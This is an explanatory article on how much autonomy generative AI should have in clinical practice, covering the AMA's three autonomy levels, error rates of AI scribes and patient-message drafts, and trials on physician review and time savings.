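# Generative AI in Clinical Practice: Full, Supervised and Prohibited Autonomy

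## What full, supervised and prohibited autonomy mean

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or speech. In medicine it is mostly large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Doctors have quickly taken up AI of all kinds. In the American Medical Association's yearly survey, 81 percent of physicians reported using it at work, up from 38 percent in 2023, most often to summarise research or help with clinical documentation (*AMA*, 2026, press release). These uses vary in their level of delegation, which is how much of a task the software completes before a clinician decides anything. A program may draft a letter that a physician reads and signs, or it may send the letter by itself. Medicine has no settled way of choosing the level of delegation.

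The three categories of autonomy come from the American Medical Association's *Generative AI in Medicine and Health Care* (2024), an informational report that the association's Council on Long Range Planning and Development wrote in 2023. The council reasons that because LLMs predict one word after another and their outputs "may mix truth with patently false statements", physicians who bring them into practice must set "clear boundaries between full, supervised, and proscribed [prohibited] autonomy".

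The council was hopeful about paperwork and thought LLMs might soon handle test result notifications, work letters and prior authorizations (requests for an insurer's approval before a treatment or scan). Further ahead, it imagined a system that summarizes the hospital stay, freeing the physician to explain the next steps at the bedside. Routine use would need "careful validation, training, and ongoing monitoring".

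But the council did not assign any of these tasks to a level or give physicians a test for doing so. The closest guidance in the American Medical Association report is two rules of thumb for organisations in general: a person should check each output before using or publishing it, and generative AI should be kept away from critical decisions, "such as those involving significant resources or human welfare". Read literally, the second rule would exclude AI from most of medicine. It would even exclude prior authorizations, because a patient may go without a scan if the request goes wrong, yet the council expected that LLMs might soon handle these requests reliably.

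The council did not originate the three terms. They appear in almost the same words in *Medicine in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Brender, 2023), an essay published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that April. The council's report does not cite the essay. It does cite an editorial, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine & ChatGPT* (DiGiorgio and Ehrenfeld, 2023), which looks like a possible source because Ehrenfeld was then the association's president. The editorial makes a related argument, that AI should relieve physicians of clerical work first and be regulated more lightly there than AI that diagnoses, but it does not include the three levels.

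The council also left out the one example that showed how to draw a boundary. Brender, a young hospital doctor, usually trusts the computer's heart rate figure instead of counting the boxes on an electrocardiogram. But before calling in the catheterization team for a suspected heart attack, Brender always scrutinises the tracing. Even if the machine and the patient are the same in both cases, the consequences of a mistake are very different, because a slightly wrong heart rate seldom matters while a false alarm sends someone towards an invasive procedure.

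The association has since moved closer to criteria, though not consistently. In June 2026, its House of Delegates adopted the position that AI should be an assistive tool and not "an autonomous decision-maker", according to the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Two months later, the association and the Digital Medicine Society asked physicians to define which tasks must stay in their hands, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. In October, the association released a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task over several steps. Under this framework, as Kallur describes it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, providers should ask what the AI does, what shows that it can do it, what it may do under whose oversight,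 and who is accountable for the result. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". This could allow the autonomy that the June policy seems to rule out, but the framework doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

### Why a fluent sentence can be false

An LLM learns from a very large body of text. During training, it predicts the next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), then adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that actually follows more probable. To write, it calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, and none of these probabilities measures whether the sentence is true.

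An LLM's statements are often true because much of its training text is true and the model absorbs a good deal of it, but the same calculation also produces false statements. Suppose an LLM drafts a note for a patient with diabetes. It is likely to write "Foot examination normal" because so many real notes contain that phrase, which reads equally well whether or not anyone examined the patient's feet. A doctor who is unsure tends to write "probably" or leave a gap. An LLM can also write "probably", but a statement without such a word may still be wrong.

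That account dates from 2023, and newer products often retrieve documents and give them to the model before it writes. This helps less than one might hope. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test these systems, reports that models often cite papers that are only loosely relevant or do not fully support the claim.

A fabrication, commonly called a hallucination, is a statement that the source or the facts do not support, such as a report of a normal foot examination that never took place. An omission is clinically relevant information missing from the output, such as a patient's penicillin allergy left out of a discharge summary. Omissions are harder to notice because the reviewer can't see them on the page. The reviewer has to remember the missing fact or go back to the source, which takes up some of the time the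 software was meant to save. John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, said in the American Medical Association's *Why generative AI like ChatGPT cannot replace physicians* that ChatGPT had cut an hour's task to five minutes, and he expected people to "edit to correct the facts". The time saved depends on how quickly they can find what needs correcting.

Supervision also depends on whether clinicians check the AI's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. For example, a physician might see a worrying electrocardiogram but send the patient home because the AI suggested acid reflux. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven interview, workshop and survey studies in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, and six of those studies raised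 this overreliance as a risk. This shows that doctors and researchers are aware of the risk, but it doesn't measure how often overreliance happens.

### Who must act before the output takes effect

Defining the three levels by who in the workflow has to act before an output takes effect makes them usable. An output takes effect when it reaches the patient, enters the record, goes to the pharmacy or otherwise starts to change care.

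Under full autonomy, the software completes the case and its result stands unless someone intervenes. Under supervised autonomy, a clinician must approve each output before it takes effect. A prohibited use is a task that law, professional rules or local policy forbid the AI to perform, even if its accuracy improves. Some prohibitions are partial. A hospital might prohibit full autonomy but allow supervised autonomy, for example by letting software draft letters that give patients their cancer results but not send them.

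"Supervised" autonomy covers two arrangements that are easily confused. In one, the AI drafts a note, message or order and the clinician signs it. In the other, the AI only gives advice and the clinician writes the order. In both, a clinician decides before anything reaches the patient, but the effects of inattention differ. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it passes on all its errors, while one who ignores advice passes on none of the AI's errors but loses whatever was right in it. Approving drafts therefore depends more on careful reading, and using advice depends more on the clinician's willingness to weigh a second opinion.

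The timing of review matters just as much. Review can stop an error only if it happens before release. Later review, whether of every case or a sample, can only discover the error and perhaps limit the damage, so it belongs with full autonomy. If software sends a prescription on Monday and a physician looks at it on Friday, the patient may have been taking the wrong dose for four days. Everyday speech blurs this distinction, and so does Brender's comparison of AI with a trainee whom a senior doctor supervises, since senior doctors often hear about a trainee's night-time decisions the next morning.

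Full autonomy can still involve clinicians. A system may escalate unusual cases, which means handing them to a doctor to decide. The weakness is that the software usually chooses which cases to escalate. If it fails to detect that a patient falls outside its limits, no clinician learns of it until later.

Whether medicine should give AI more autonomy is disputed. In an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argued that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at much of the thinking in medicine. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported that they also claimed keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse, and that an opponent asked who would want an LLM to treat their chest pain in the emergency room. Two of the co-authors, identified by TechTarget as the head of Curai Health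 and the founder of Khosla Ventures, have a commercial interest in the answer.

Human review of an AI's output can add more errors than it removes. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors but wrongly overrules a share *w* of the correct outputs, review reduces the number of errors only when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. Suppose a hypothetical reviewer corrects half the errors and wrongly overrules 2 percent of the correct outputs. If the AI errs in 5 percent of cases, review removes 2.5 errors per hundred cases and adds 1.9. If the AI errs in 2 percent, review removes 1 and adds almost 2. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is untrue in medicine, and a reviewer who catches a few lethal mistakes may be worth having even if they introduce many trivial ones. Judging whether review helps still requires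 measuring *d* and *w* for each task.

### Two published scales

Researchers have proposed finer gradings, two of which map only partly onto the three terms. Ye and colleagues sort medical LLMs by what the system may do. At L0, it explains general medicine ("What is MRI?") but gives no personal advice. At L1, it restructures and summarises information, such as by pulling the medication list out of a discharge note. At L2, it makes recommendations, such as whether an MRI suits this patient. At L3, the highest level, it plans and uses other software to gather earlier results, draft an order and queue it for a clinician's signature. Even L3 falls short of full autonomy, because a clinician still has to sign the order.

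The L0–L3 scale ranks a system by the kind of action it takes, while the three autonomy terms rank it by the human check required, so a system can be low on one and high on the other. Explaining what an MRI is, for example, is a low-risk task at the bottom of the scale, but a chatbot that does this for a patient has full autonomy because no clinician has to act before the patient gets the answer.

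*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents centred on medical imaging, describes three levels of autonomy that borrow from the gradings for self-driving cars and surgical robots. These levels correspond more closely to the amount of human checking. According to the survey, no current system fully reaches Level 3, which covers an entire workflow, from checking the quality of a scan to booking the follow-up. This does not rule out full autonomy over one narrow step.

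| Level | What the system does | Who acts before the output takes effect | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, L0 | Explains general medical knowledge | Nobody, if a patient reads the answer directly | Full |
| L1 | Extracts and summarises information | A clinician, if one checks the result before use | Supervised; full without the check |
| L2 | Recommends for a particular patient | The clinician who receives the advice | Supervised; full if the patient receives and follows it directly |
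| L3 | Plans, drafts an order, queues it | The clinician who signs | Supervised |
| Zhu and colleagues, Level 1 | Answers queries, fills in report templates | The clinician who confirms | Supervised |
| Level 2 | Breaks a task into steps, uses tools, presents results | The clinician who reviews | Supervised |
| Level 3 | Runs a workflow from end to end | Nobody, except in escalated cases | Full |

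Prohibited use has no row in the table because both scales describe systems, and a prohibition is a decision people make about a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on AI agents in general, argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a hospital can limit a very capable model to drafting but let a simple program send reminders without supervision.

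### The physician's own autonomy

Writers on medical AI also use "autonomy" to mean the professional autonomy of doctors. Grosser and colleagues found no agreed definition of it, though most accounts include clinical freedoms as well as social and economic ones. Of the seven components they used, three concern the job: choice of specialty and place of practice, control over earnings, and control over the nature and volume of tasks. The other four concern care: which patients to accept, how to diagnose and treat them, how others evaluate the care, and how far the physician directs other professionals.

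Software can gain autonomy without physicians losing theirs. For example, software that sends routine letters unattended has full autonomy over that task, and the physician gains time for harder work. Participants in all seven studies that Grosser and colleagues reviewed expected such gains in efficiency, but participants in five also feared for doctors' clinical decision-making. Most of these hopes and fears were guesses, because only one study had deliberately recruited people with experience of medical AI.

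A hospital may require its doctors to follow an AI's recommendations unless they justify a refusal in writing. The AI still has only supervised autonomy, since a doctor signs every order, but the doctor has lost some control over diagnosis and treatment. In November 2026, the American Medical Association's delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws that shield physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, as NewsBreak reported in *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would protect doctors' professional autonomy and make their supervision more meaningful, because a doctor's approval means little if they cannot safely refuse.

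## Visit notes written by AI and signed by the physician

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb et al., 2026) ranks these scribes among the clinical AI tools that doctors have adopted fastest over the past two years. They are a clear case of supervised autonomy, because the software writes the whole note but a physician has to sign it. How much supervision the signature provides depends on how often the drafts are wrong and what the physician can notice when signing.

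### From recording to signature

The physician tells the patient about the recording and starts it, often on a phone. At Stanford, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the AI drafts four parts of the note within minutes after the recording ends: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section documents that the patient knew about the recording and that the clinician reviewed the text.

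Speech recognition first turns the recording into a transcript, which should be faithful to what people said. An LLM then turns the transcript into a draft note, choosing what to include and how to arrange it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that this second step requires judgement.

Transcription can introduce misheard words into the note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch-speaking clinic report that their scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Mistakes this absurd are fairly safe because anyone who reads the note will catch them, but a wrong dose or one real drug name in place of another would look normal.

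The software can also attribute words to the wrong person. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of AI across the clinical workflow, lists this error alongside omission and fabrication. If a daughter mentions her own migraines at her mother's appointment, the software may add migraine to the mother's medical history.

Other errors enter when the LLM writes the note. It may add a finding from an examination that never took place, such as "chest clear" when the physician listened only to the heart. It may leave out a symptom that the patient mentions on the way out. If the physician says "we should check your kidney function", the draft may record the test as done, and the next doctor will look for a result that doesn't exist. The cardiology clinic once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had talked about their cancer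 treatment. If the physician had signed the draft, the note would have presented this as the cardiologist's advice.

The physician's edit is the step that is supposed to remove all of these errors.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted the errors sentence by sentence. In each of 18 experiments, they had GPT-4 write notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Between experiments they changed the prompt (the written instructions to the model) or the order of the steps. The resulting 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences.

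The team recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked every sentence in the note that the transcript did not support and every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

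The doctors found 191 unsupported sentences, or 1.47 percent, and judged 84 of them (44 percent) major. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45 percent, and judged 286 of these omissions (17 percent) major. The paper calls all 191 unsupported sentences hallucinations. All of them are fabrications in the broader sense of the word, but the paper uses "fabrication" only for the 82 that contained invented information. Another 56 denied something that was true, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody had mentioned.

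The notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications, with averages of 0.64 and 0.19 per note. Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are the more dangerous kind of error because a larger share of them were major. That is right for any single error, but it doesn't account for how much more common omissions were. The two headline percentages make this hard to see because fabrications are measured as a share of the note's sentences and omissions as a share of the much longer transcript.

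Changing the prompt made a large difference, though not always for the better.

| Instructions to the model | Fabrications in 25 notes | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (Experiment 3) | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with detailed style rules (Experiment 8) | 1 major | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts first, then write the note (Experiment 5) | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
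| Fill set fields for the record system, first version (Experiment 6) | 4 in total | 61 | 130 |
| Fill set fields, last version (Experiment 11) | 3 in total, 2 of them major | 0 | 54 |

In Experiment 3, the researchers told the model that its decisions were "life or death". In the more successful Experiment 8, they replaced this with specific rules, such as recording every important negative finding and always documenting whether the patient has drug allergies. They changed several things at once, so it's unclear which rule helped. The fall from four major fabrications to one could be chance. The fall from 61 major omissions to none is much less likely to be, but the researchers compared prompts on the same consultations, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

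Experiment 5 is the most worrying result for a hospital that buys a scribe. Having the model extract the facts before writing the note produced six times as many fabrications as the structured prompt in Experiment 3, even though the extra step seems like a safety measure. The researchers rejected the change because they had counted the errors, but a physician using a commercial scribe would probably not know if the vendor had made a similar one.

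Clinicians' notes also contain errors. In one experiment, notes written by clinicians contained slightly more fabrications than the model's notes but fewer omissions. A fair evaluation of an AI scribe should therefore compare its notes with those that tired doctors write.

The 1.47 percent rate comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4, not a current product, and includes results from prompts that the researchers later rejected, so a good scribe today may well do better. But the doctors checked the notes against transcripts, so a misheard word in a transcript would not have counted as an error. The consultations were also mock ones, and real ones are messier. All the authors worked for Tortus, which makes a scribe.

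*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes for each of 14 cases. On average, 86 percent of the errors were omissions. The number of errors varied considerably between notes on the same case, so a physician who has checked one good draft can't assume that the next will be as good.

### From sentences to whole notes

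Physicians sign whole notes, so the rate per sentence needs converting. Suppose a note has 30 sentences, close to the average of 29 in the Asgari study, and each has a 1.47 percent chance of being a fabrication. If the errors are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 30 sentences are sound is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.64. The chance of at least one fabrication is therefore

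1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

About 36 percent of notes would contain a fabrication. By the same calculation, about 18 percent would contain a major fabrication, since these made up 0.65 percent of sentences.

However, the errors are probably not independent. Because each word in a draft depends on the ones before it, an early mistake makes later mistakes that agree with it more likely. If the draft wrongly gives the patient a history of asthma, the assessment may mention asthma and the plan may include an inhaler. Some consultations are also harder than others, with several people talking or several problems at once. The software versions differ in quality too. Experiment 5, one of 18 experiments, produced 54 of the 191 fabrications.

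Clustering leaves the average unchanged but concentrates the errors in fewer notes. If fabrications always came in pairs, a 30-sentence note would have 15 chances of a pair, and only about 20 percent of notes would be affected, each with at least two fabrications. Clustering may make supervision harder, because a physician who has read ten clean drafts in a row has less reason to read the eleventh closely.

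### What physicians gain

Physicians accept having to check AI-written notes because AI scribes are meant to spare them typing. Two randomised trials, both published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, tested how much physicians benefit.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual note-writing. Physicians with Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). Those with DAX cut theirs by 1.7 percent, which could easily be chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 for DAX. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of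 their visits, which dilutes any effect.

Scores for burnout, workload and exhaustion improved modestly with both scribes, but the researchers wanted larger trials to confirm this. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the team recruited participants through leadership referrals and department-wide emails. The participants were therefore not a random sample of the profession.

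UCLA's physicians reported encountering clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The trial recorded one mild adverse event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. That is reassuring about immediate harm, but the count includes only events that someone noticed and reported, and a false entry in a patient's history may not cause harm for years.

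The University of Wisconsin trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but the start times are random. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians, received a scribe made by Abridge. They started in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Researchers can compare the same clinician before and after getting the scribe, and use the clinicians who are still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it.

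Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Time in notes fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. After-hours work fell by half an hour a day, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3 percent of observations. UW Health's press release *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a larger saving in documentation time, 30 minutes a day.

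Burnout fell more than one would expect from 21 minutes. Enthusiasm may explain part of the drop, since the participants had to be willing to use the tool, knew when they had it and rated their own burnout. Listening to a patient may also be less tiring when one isn't typing. Nearly all of the ten clinicians the team interviewed said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the software.

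*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a larger study, by Rotenstein and colleagues, that found similar savings. The study compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic institutions. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. The gap is small enough that it may be due to chance, though clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the record.

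These clinicians were not randomly assigned to use the scribe, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports the largest reductions among clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits, but most used it less often. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that 577 adopters used it for at least half of their notes and 780 used it for fewer, but gives no usage figure for the other 452.

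### Accuracy and billing in the Wisconsin trial

The Wisconsin team also scored 7,966 randomly chosen notes for quality. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, which covered fabrications, and 4.57 for thoroughness, which covered major omissions. These are good scores for a commercial product in real clinics, but they don't show how many notes contained a dangerous error, because a few very bad notes barely change an average. The trial's playbook also lists an LLM as the judge for this scale, and it may miss the same errors as the LLM that wrote the note.

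For billing, professional coders set the standard for a sample of 6,110 notes, half of which clinicians had written with the scribe. Those notes averaged 6.87 out of 10 for how well the documentation matched the final billing diagnosis, and the others averaged 5.94. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the two groups of visits may have differed, although the team balanced the sample by clinician and type of note.

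A closer match between note and bill is useful to a hospital, but both can still be wrong. If the draft describes an examination that never took place and the hospital bills for it, the note and bill match. The physician therefore has another reason to read the note before signing it, since the signature may support a charge as well as a medical record.

### Chatbots that no hospital installed

The trials studied AI scribes that a health system had chosen, connected to its records and taught people to use. A doctor can also paste notes into ChatGPT without asking anyone. Between January and March 2026, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed professionals at a large Romanian hospital about this kind of use for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026). They invited 315 physicians, nurses and public health specialists and analysed 126 replies.

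Fifty-six of the respondents (44 percent) used generative AI for clinical documentation at least weekly, and 89 percent of these regular users used ChatGPT. Most of them wrote referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries with it. Among residents (doctors in specialist training), 29 of 36 were regular users. Only about one respondent in five knew of any institutional guidance on generative AI. The survey did not cover whether users had entered details that could identify a patient, so the risk to confidentiality is unknown.

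Regular users estimated that they checked 70 percent of outputs line by line before these entered the record, though people tend to overestimate their own checking. Thirty-six of the 56 had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. This does not give an error rate, because someone who saw one error in a thousand letters counts the same as someone who saw one every day.

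Users who trusted the output more checked less of it (a correlation of −0.31). Those who had found a serious error checked 74 percent of outputs, compared with 64 percent among those who hadn't. Finding an error may make users more careful, but people who check more also find more errors. A survey at one point in time can't separate these two explanations.

These responses came from one hospital, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners in which one in four used such tools, mostly for documentation. Of those users, 95 percent had received no professional training in the tools. An institution can't set a level of delegation for a tool it doesn't know about, so the individual user decides.

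### What a signature can check

A physician who signs the note soon after the visit has an advantage over other reviewers because they were in the room. They know whether they examined the patient's lungs and whether they ordered the blood test or only talked about it. In the Asgari study, major fabrications were most common in the plan, which the physician decided, so a physician who reads that section carefully should catch many of them.

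The physician's memory is much less help in catching omissions. More than half of the major omissions in the Asgari study concerned the patient's current problem, and about a third concerned past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family or social circumstances. The patient may have mentioned these details only once, in passing, so they are hard to recall five minutes later and probably impossible to recall at the end of a clinic with 20 patients. The signature therefore provides decent supervision of what the physician did, but only weak supervision of what the patient reported.

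The physician's signature is an even weaker safeguard when nobody reads the draft. Suppose 36 percent of drafts contain a fabrication. If a physician reads 70 percent of the drafts, as the Romanian respondents claimed to do with their chatbot drafts, and catches every fabrication in them, about 11 percent of the signed notes would still contain one. At 50 patients a week, the median in the Wisconsin trial, that is five or six notes. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different tools and settings, but the share would be higher if the physician missed any fabrications while reading.

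The time a physician spends in notes includes time spent checking them, so a physician who stops reading the drafts looks more efficient. The savings at UCLA (9.5 percent) and Wisconsin (21 minutes) don't separate time saved by typing less from any time saved by reading less. A statement that the clinician reviewed the note, like the one at Stanford, doesn't prove that the review happened, since a physician can sign it without reading anything.

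An error becomes harder to find once the physician has signed the note. For example, a patient mentions having had a seizure ten years ago, but the AI's draft records "no history of seizures" and the physician signs it. A month later, a colleague reads the note, sees no need to ask again and copies the line into a new one. A third doctor, who is considering bupropion (an antidepressant that can trigger seizures), finds two notes that agree. The second looks like confirmation but adds no evidence. By then the first physician has forgotten the conversation, and the recording may no longer exist.

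The trials were not designed to measure how often this happens. Letters probably carry the greatest risk because, as Stoiacovici and colleagues point out, the clinicians who act on a discharge summary usually did not see the care it describes.

Requiring physicians to sign AI-drafted notes can also be unfair to them. Abdelqader and colleagues argue that human review of AI drafts is "not optional", but warn against systems that transfer liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control. An AI scribe can become such a system if a hospital uses the time saved to schedule more patients and still holds the physician responsible for every sentence.

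Better tools could help physicians check notes more reliably before signing them. When the doctors in the Asgari study checked a note, their screen highlighted the closest matching passage in the transcript for each sentence. To help them find omissions, it also highlighted the closest match in the note for each sentence of the transcript. A scribe with this feature would let physicians check the draft against what people said instead of against their own memory. This would take longer, so a hospital that wants real supervision has to schedule time for it.

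## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

Many patients now write to their doctors through a portal, which is a website or app linked to their medical record. Answering these messages is a lot of work, and drafting replies was one of the first tasks hospitals gave to LLMs inside the record system. More than 100 American health systems use such tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Like ambient scribes, these tools have supervised autonomy, because a clinician has to send each reply.

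### From message to reply

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large Dutch hospital uses GPT-4 to draft replies. Each incoming message falls into one of four categories (general questions, test results, medications or paperwork), each with its own prompt. The software adds the patient's message and selected parts of the record, such as age, allergies, current medicines and future appointments, and GPT-4 writes a draft. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and starts either from the draft or from a blank reply. The hospital disabled immediate sending, so the clinician has to open the draft before sending it.

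An error in a reply is more urgent than an error in a visit note. A colleague may question a note before anyone acts on it, but a patient may follow a reply the same evening. Patients will also struggle to check a reply. Someone who asks whether a swollen calf can wait until Monday will notice if the reply doesn't mention the calf, but they don't know whether the swelling is serious.

A physician who signs a visit note was in the room, whereas one who answers a message has only the patient's words and the record, and may not have seen the patient for a year. But messages are short, and it is much easier to compare a draft with an 80-word message than with a 20-minute conversation.

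### Drafts that changed the doctors' answers

An early warning came from a 2023 simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reported in *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 invented 100 messages from cancer patients, an oncologist edited them for realism, and GPT-4 drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until the replies were clinically acceptable.

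The oncologists judged that the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1 percent) and a risk of death in one (0.6 percent). Two physicians rated 56 of the drafts and one physician rated the other 44, so these are shares of ratings, not drafts. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the situation was. Wrong medical facts were less of a problem, so a model's score on a medical exam is weak evidence of whether its replies are safe.

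The drafts also changed what the doctors told patients. Without a draft, the oncologists wrote 34 words on average and were more likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what they would do next. The drafts averaged 169 words and contained more education and self-care advice. The edited replies averaged 160 words, and their content differed significantly from the doctors' own replies but not from the drafts.

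Doctors also agreed with each other more when they edited AI drafts. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.10 for the replies doctors wrote themselves and 0.52 for the edited drafts. The doctors had started from the same drafts, so the higher agreement may reflect sentences they left in place rather than better advice.

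Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. A more innocent explanation is that the instructions asked for an acceptable reply, so doctors may have reasonably left in self-care advice that they would not have bothered to type. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases the patient receives a reply with the model's emphasis.

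If a draft can change whether a doctor tells a patient to come in, as the Boston result suggests, it influences a clinical decision, whatever its maker intended. That is hard to reconcile with the Dutch hospital's reasons for treating its tool as outside the European rules for medical devices, which were that it had no medical purpose and gave no clinical decision support. Chen and colleagues wanted these tools evaluated as rigorously as any other medical device software.

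### How many faulty drafts physicians sent

Biro and colleagues tested how often doctors overlooked dangerous drafts, which the Boston study did not measure, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics, one draft misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

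In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90 percent said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent thought them safe to use.

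Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly concluded that those physicians had reviewed the draft carefully.

The study was small, so its miss rate is only a rough estimate. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, or less careful when they have many more messages to answer. The share of faulty drafts was also high, at 22 percent. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance falls when most drafts are fine, so physicians might miss a larger share of errors if the system made fewer of them.

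*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on automated checking of clinical notes, points out that the physicians caught roughly the same share of omissions as of factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. There were only four faulty drafts, so this is weak evidence that the rates are equal, but it suggests that physicians can overlook a false statement about as easily as an omission.

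### What happens in real inboxes

In practice, clinicians ignore many of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4 percent of the drafts. Usage rose from 12 to 20 percent as the hospital refined its prompts.

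The Dutch hospital's figure looks much higher, at 58 percent of 919 replies, but it includes every reply that clinicians started from the draft, and in most of those they deleted nearly all of it. They kept a tenth or more of the suggested text in only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total. Neurologists started from the draft 95 percent of the time and oncologists 21 percent. All specialties shared the same prompts, which may have suited some kinds of question better than others.

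The time savings are small or absent. In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per reply, compared with 157 for those who wrote from scratch. That difference could easily be due to chance. Those who used the draft spent less time writing (74 seconds against 88) but more time reading before they began (53 against 34). *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises an earlier study of 10,679 replies that also found longer reading times, no change in reply times and longer replies.

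The New York clinicians answered about 20 seconds (6.76 percent) faster with a draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. However, the researchers estimated that reading the patient's message and reviewing the draft took 135 percent longer than reading the message alone. The system also drafted replies to the 80 percent of messages that were never answered, so any time spent reading those drafts was wasted.

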